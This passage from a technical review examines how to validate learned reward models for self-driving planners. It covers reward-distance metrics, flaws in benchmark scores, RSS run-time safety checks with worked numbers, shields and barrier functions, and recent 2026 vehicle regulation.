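of true return compared with the best policy for the true reward R. ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K measures how well the test data cover what the two policies do. If a path into a low trailer makes up 1 in 10,000 test examples but 1 in 100 of the optimised planner's trajectories, K has to be at least 100. With ‖R‖ = 0.5, D = 0.05 and γ = 0, the bound is then 40, which is useless for scores between 0 and 1. Even with perfect coverage, where K = 1, it is 0.4.

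One of their experiments shows the effect of poor coverage. They trained a simulated point to move around a wall to a goal, and built a faulty reward called Mirage that gives a higher score near one distant place than at the goal. On data from random movement, which seldom reaches that place, Mirage was only 0.017 from the true reward. Two useful learned rewards were farther away, at 0.036 and 0.069. On data from an expert, the distance to Mirage was almost zero. Mixing expert and random movement raised the distance to 0.397, because the point often got around the wall and then strayed. Policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, against −5.2 for the true reward.

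Recorded human driving resembles the expert data in this experiment. To detect a driving version of Mirage, developers would have to add the planner's own proposals and the results of a search for overrated trajectories.

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) criticise EPIC because its guarantee covers only optimal policies, and trained policies are rarely optimal. Their alternative bounds the loss for every pair of policies. Unlike EPIC, however, it requires a model of how the environment responds to each action, which in driving includes how other road users react. Both methods need the true reward, or an accepted stand-in for it, so neither can reveal that the labelling rule ranks the wrong behaviour higher.

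### Testing the planner again

The usual alternative is to train a planner on the reward model and watch it drive. This tests every step between a score and the car's movement, but the result can be misleading. If the planner drives badly, either the reward or the training algorithm may be at fault. If it drives well, the reward may still be wrong about situations the test didn't contain. Suppose the correct ranking at the left turn, from best to worst, is waiting, rolling forward, and turning ahead of the oncoming car, but the reward model swaps the last two. The car will wait and pass the test. If it has already entered the junction and can no longer wait, it will turn ahead of the oncoming car instead of rolling forward.

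Gleave and colleagues give a similar example with two rewards on a small grid. Both have the same best path when every step goes as intended, so a test under those conditions would show no difference between them. But one reward puts a large penalty beside that path. When steps can slip in the wrong direction, only that reward's best policy takes a detour. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

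A useful retest therefore changes the conditions, lets the car's actions affect what happens next, and includes measures that the reward left out. Training can worsen those measures, as it did with extended comfort in ReCogDrive. *Beyond the Benchmark* also found that a planner's open-loop score rose while its closed-loop success fell.

Closed-loop totals can hide failures of their own. *SafeDrive* (2026) lists the factors behind Bench2Drive's driving score, which multiplies the completed share of each route by a penalty for every infraction:

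| Infraction | Factor |
|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 |
| Other collision | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 |
| Failing to give way | 0.70 |
| Driving too slowly | 0.70 |

A planner that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route scores 50, the same as one that stops halfway without hitting anybody. Driving too slowly lowers the score as much as running a red light. Reporting how often each type of event occurred would distinguish these cases.

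In a July 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues make this criticism of combined scores in general, and add that papers don't always report how the gates work. They also warn that a total may rise through one easy component, which can happen with PDMS. Suppose a planner raises its average progress from 80 to 88 per cent while its collision score falls from 98.5 to 96.5. With a time-to-collision score of 95 and full marks elsewhere, the total rises from about 88 to about 90, although the share of points lost to collisions has more than doubled.

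The survey also found that NAVSIM scores are now too close together to be of much help in judging which method is better. Of the 21 planners it lists with a PDMS, 18 score between 89.1 and 91.7. If the standard deviation of 0.56 between training runs in *NAVSIM* is typical, two equally good planners would differ by more than 1.6 points about one time in 20, and the highest-scoring of 20 equally good versions would beat their average by about one point through luck alone.

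Only three of the listed planners have results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. EvaDrive has a NAVSIM PDMS of 94.9 and a Bench2Drive driving score of 64.96, and DriveDPO has 90.0 and 62.02. AutoVLA has the lowest PDMS of the three, 89.1, and by far the highest driving score, 78.84. Three planners are too few to establish a general relation between the two scores, but nothing in these results supports using PDMS in place of a closed-loop test. Yang and colleagues recommend harder scenes such as navhard, where differences between components remain visible, but they list navhard results for only two planners.

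### One trajectory through a run-time check

A run-time safety check examines the planned trajectory while the car drives, without using the reward model's score. Suppose the car is travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h), 40 metres behind a tractor that is pulling a low trailer at 8 metres per second. The planner's highest-scoring trajectory keeps the car at 14 metres per second for four seconds.

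The collision check first needs the positions and speeds of nearby road users, and a prediction of where they will be at each step of the trajectory. If the trailer keeps its speed, the gap shrinks by 6 metres every second. After four seconds the gap is still 16 metres, so a check limited to four seconds would pass the trajectory even if its data and prediction for the trailer were perfect.

The next step is to test whether the car could still stop if the tractor suddenly braked. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules for this purpose at Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems. They call it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its minimum distance between two vehicles travelling in the same direction is

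d = v_r·t + ½·a·t² + (v_r + a·t)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or 0 if the result is negative. The speeds of the rear and front vehicles are v_r and v_f, and t is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to a during that time and then brakes at b or harder, while the front vehicle brakes at no more than B.

With t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the numbers are:

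- Before it responds, the car covers 7 + 0.25 = 7.25 metres and reaches 15 metres per second.
- It then needs 15² / 8 = 28.1 metres to stop.
- The trailer stops within 8² / 16 = 4 metres.
- The minimum distance is 7.25 + 28.1 − 4 = 31.4 metres.

The gap is large enough at first but falls below 31.4 metres after about 1.4 seconds, so the check rejects the trajectory. The planner can then offer its next candidate. If that trajectory slows the car by 2 metres per second every second until it matches the trailer's speed, the gap never falls below 31 metres. At 8 metres per second, the car needs a gap of only 10.4 metres, so this trajectory passes.

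If no candidate passes, the car carries out a *fallback manoeuvre* that doesn't come from the planner. In this case it could stay in its lane and brake at 4 metres per second squared until the distance is safe again. The overall design resembles the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, well-tested controller takes over from a complex one. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to RSS, cites Simplex among related work.

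RSS also has rules for sideways distance, right of way and hidden road users. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the aim of RSS as separating assertive driving, which society accepts, from aggressive driving. If every car followed the rules, there would be no accidents, but a car that follows them can still be hit by one that doesn't.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a formal proof that the rule for the direction of travel prevents collisions. The researchers expressed the rule and the cars' motion in KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems. They also derived monitors that detect when simulated cars stop behaving as the proof assumes. The proof is stronger evidence than any number of test drives without a crash, but it applies only while its assumptions about speed, distance and braking are true.

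### Shields and barrier functions

RSS is one way to define safety at run time. *Shielding* and *control barrier functions* are more general methods, and they intervene differently.

A shield uses a list or map of safe states, from which some sequence of actions can always avoid an accident. It allows an action only if every possible next state is safe, and otherwise replaces the action. In the trailer example, it could let the car continue at 14 metres per second until one more step would make the gap too small, and then force it to brake. A shield can represent rules with distinct cases, such as a red light or a right of way. But computing the safe states becomes difficult as the number of road users and possible positions grows.

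A control barrier function h(x) is a formula that is positive while the car's state x is safe and 0 at the edge of safety. The method changes the planned acceleration u as little as possible while keeping

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α sets how quickly the car may approach the edge. Suppose the car must stay at least two seconds behind the trailer. With a gap g and a speed v, h = g − 2v, which is 40 − 28 = 12 in the example. The gap changes by −6 metres per second and the speed by u, so with α = 0.25 the condition becomes

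−6 − 2u ≥ −0.25 × 12

which requires u ≤ −1.5. The car therefore starts braking gently at once, whereas the shield would have waited and braked hard later.

The gentler response suits passengers, but the formula guarantees safety only if the car can always brake as hard as it requires. Suppose the trailer is stationary and the car is two seconds behind it, so h = 0. The condition then requires braking at 7 metres per second squared. If the car can manage only 4, no permitted action satisfies the condition, and the developers should have chosen a larger distance. A barrier function also works poorly for choices such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, where a small move towards either side is worse than committing to one.

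### When the check is wrong

All three methods depend on the car's sensor data. If the software estimates the trailer's speed at 10 metres per second instead of 8, the RSS distance falls to 29.1 metres and the predicted gap shrinks more slowly. The check then predicts a problem after 2.7 seconds instead of 1.4. New measurements may correct the estimate in time, but a trailer that the sensors never detect won't be included in the calculation.

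The check therefore helps most when its errors differ from those of the reward model. If 0.4 per cent of selected trajectories are unsafe and the check independently misses 1 per cent of those, unsafe trajectories that get through make up 0.004 per cent of all selected trajectories. If both rely on the same camera features and miss the same trailers, the share can remain as high as 0.4 per cent. Separate sensors or detection software reduce this overlap, although fog or heavy rain can affect several sensors at once.

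The braking assumptions can also be wrong. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the calculated 31.4 metres would be too short, and in the worst case the formula allows for, the car would hit the stopped trailer at 7.5 metres per second. The response time also has to include the planner's computation. Among the planners that Yang and colleagues cite, Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds from input to output, and many papers don't report this time. In the example, another tenth of a second of delay would add 2.3 metres to the required distance.

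More cautious assumptions cause more unnecessary stops. When both vehicles travel at 14 metres per second, the formula requires 23 metres between them. If another car moves into that space and leaves a gap of 10 metres, the gap is immediately too short, and the fallback brakes even if the other car isn't slowing down. False detections also cause unnecessary stops. A check that runs ten times a second and wrongly triggers once in 100,000 runs would brake without reason about every 2.8 hours. Such braking can itself do harm, as sudden stops have injured robotaxi test drivers.

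A developer can reduce the required distance by assuming that the vehicle in front won't brake harder than 6 metres per second squared. At equal speeds this reduces it from 23 to 19 metres, but the guarantee no longer holds if the other driver brakes harder. The fallback could also start more gently after a cut-in, but that would weaken the guarantee too.

The way the planner uses the check can also weaken it. Suppose the reward model ranks ten trajectories that hit a trailer above every safe one, and the check has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing each of them. If the planner goes down the ranking until a trajectory passes, the chance that the car follows one of the ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Repeated attempts therefore let the planner exploit errors in the check as well as in the reward model. Switching to the fallback after one or two rejections limits this effect,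 but makes the car stop more often.

Training with the check switched on creates a related problem. Suppose the planner proposes driving into the trailer and the check brakes. If the reward depends only on how the car moved, the unsafe proposal may earn as much as a safe one. In that case, the reward doesn't teach the planner to slow down by itself, and the planner may come to rely on the check, including in situations where the check fails.

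One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the planner's score for every intervention. In the earlier trailer example, the planner that didn't slow down scored 0.92 and the one that did scored 0.90. If the check prevented the crash and the first planner kept its 0.92, a penalty of 0.1 would reduce this to 0.82, so slowing down would score higher. But the planner could also learn to stay just outside the distance at which the check intervenes. Developers can look for both effects by testing the planner in simulation with the check on and off, and by counting interventions. If interventions increase while the crash rate stays constant, the planner has become less safe, even if the car as a whole has not.

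A planner trained without the check doesn't learn to rely on it, but it also gets no training in driving after an intervention. It may stall, or speed up again immediately and trigger another intervention.

### Standards and regulation

Three technical standards apply to parts of this problem. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that occur without a component failure, such as those caused by an inadequate specification or by sensors that can't handle a situation. A reward that ranks a crash above waiting fits that description. UL 4600 centres on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an autonomous product is acceptably safe for its intended use. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. These standards mainly govern how developers analyse hazards and support their claims, and none sets a maximum miss rate for a reward model.

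Regulators have recently moved in the same direction. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the two instruments as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. A United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July explains that an adopted UN Regulation takes effect for every party to the underlying agreement that hasn't objected or opted out.

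GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposed global regulation, which requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system, test virtually, on a track and on real roads, document a safety case, and monitor its vehicles after release. These duties apply to the whole driving system. In University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of automated-vehicle safety, calls the approach "technology neutral". A manufacturer can therefore use a learned reward, a hand-written one or none.

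The rules could still affect a reward model indirectly. A reward model that selects trajectories in the car is part of the system whose safety the manufacturer has to demonstrate. One used only in training could come under the safety management system, which covers how the manufacturer develops the vehicle. An amendment proposed in June 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation tool. Replayed traffic that doesn't react would be one such limitation. Manufacturers would also have to describe how the system responds to failures, including fallback operation and the use of diverse systems. This requirement is more relevant to the run-time check than to the reward.

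In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, which represents motoring organisations, welcomed the regulations but described them as a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology. Their effect will depend largely on what evidence assessors accept. A safety case that reported only a high PDMS would have the weaknesses described above. Including miss rates for each hazard and interventions per kilometre would make it much easier to challenge.

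The United States isn't bound to copy the global regulation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start incorporating all or part of such a regulation into national law, and must give its reasons if it decides it can't. The agency asked for comments on whether the draft was feasible, compatible with American standards and good for safety.

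NHTSA's other work in 2026 mostly concerns vehicles without controls for a human driver. Its *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) would drop the requirement for a gear display in such vehicles. Vimal (2026), in *US regulator proposes ending manual brake rules for driverless vehicles*, reports a similar proposal for hand- and foot-operated brakes. Neither proposal sets requirements for how a planner weighs progress against risk.

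NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), published in July, announces that the agency has begun work on performance requirements for automated driving systems. It also describes a more flexible way of overseeing the agency's existing General Exemptions, which let manufacturers sell or commercially deploy vehicles that don't meet every federal safety standard. The agency can now adjust the operating terms for automated vehicles as the system develops, so it could respond to a retrained planner more quickly than it could through a permanent standard. Companies must also report certain crashes, which lets the agency look for patterns and open investigations. A crash report can show that a car failed to slow down for a trailer, but investigators would need the developer's own records to find out whether the sensors, the reward or the planner caused the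 failure.

### What developers report

Developers' papers differ on whether rules or learned models deserve more trust. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye argue for a mathematical safety model that people can inspect, and they designed their driving system to comply with it. Chen and colleagues, several of whom work at Xiaomi, criticise rule-based scoring because it depends on detected objects, so one perception error can lead to others. They chose a small reward model partly so that it could run in real time.

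Xiaomi's criticism also applies to a run-time check based on RSS, which needs the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. But a learned reward model has to extract the same information from its camera image, and how it does so is hard to inspect. When a rule fails, an engineer can compare the measured distance with the true one and find the error.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 produces a written explanation together with its driving plan. According to Yang and colleagues, its reward includes a penalty when the explanation doesn't match the action. This can expose a planner that gives one reason and does something else, but not a mistake that the explanation and the action share. For example, if the system hasn't detected a trailer in its path, the explanation "the road ahead is clear" is consistent with driving towards it at 14 metres per second.

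Some developers also report testing their planners, including DriveAnchor and RAD-2, on real vehicles. Yang and colleagues note that the results are hard to compare because the vehicles, sensors, routes and measures differ so much.
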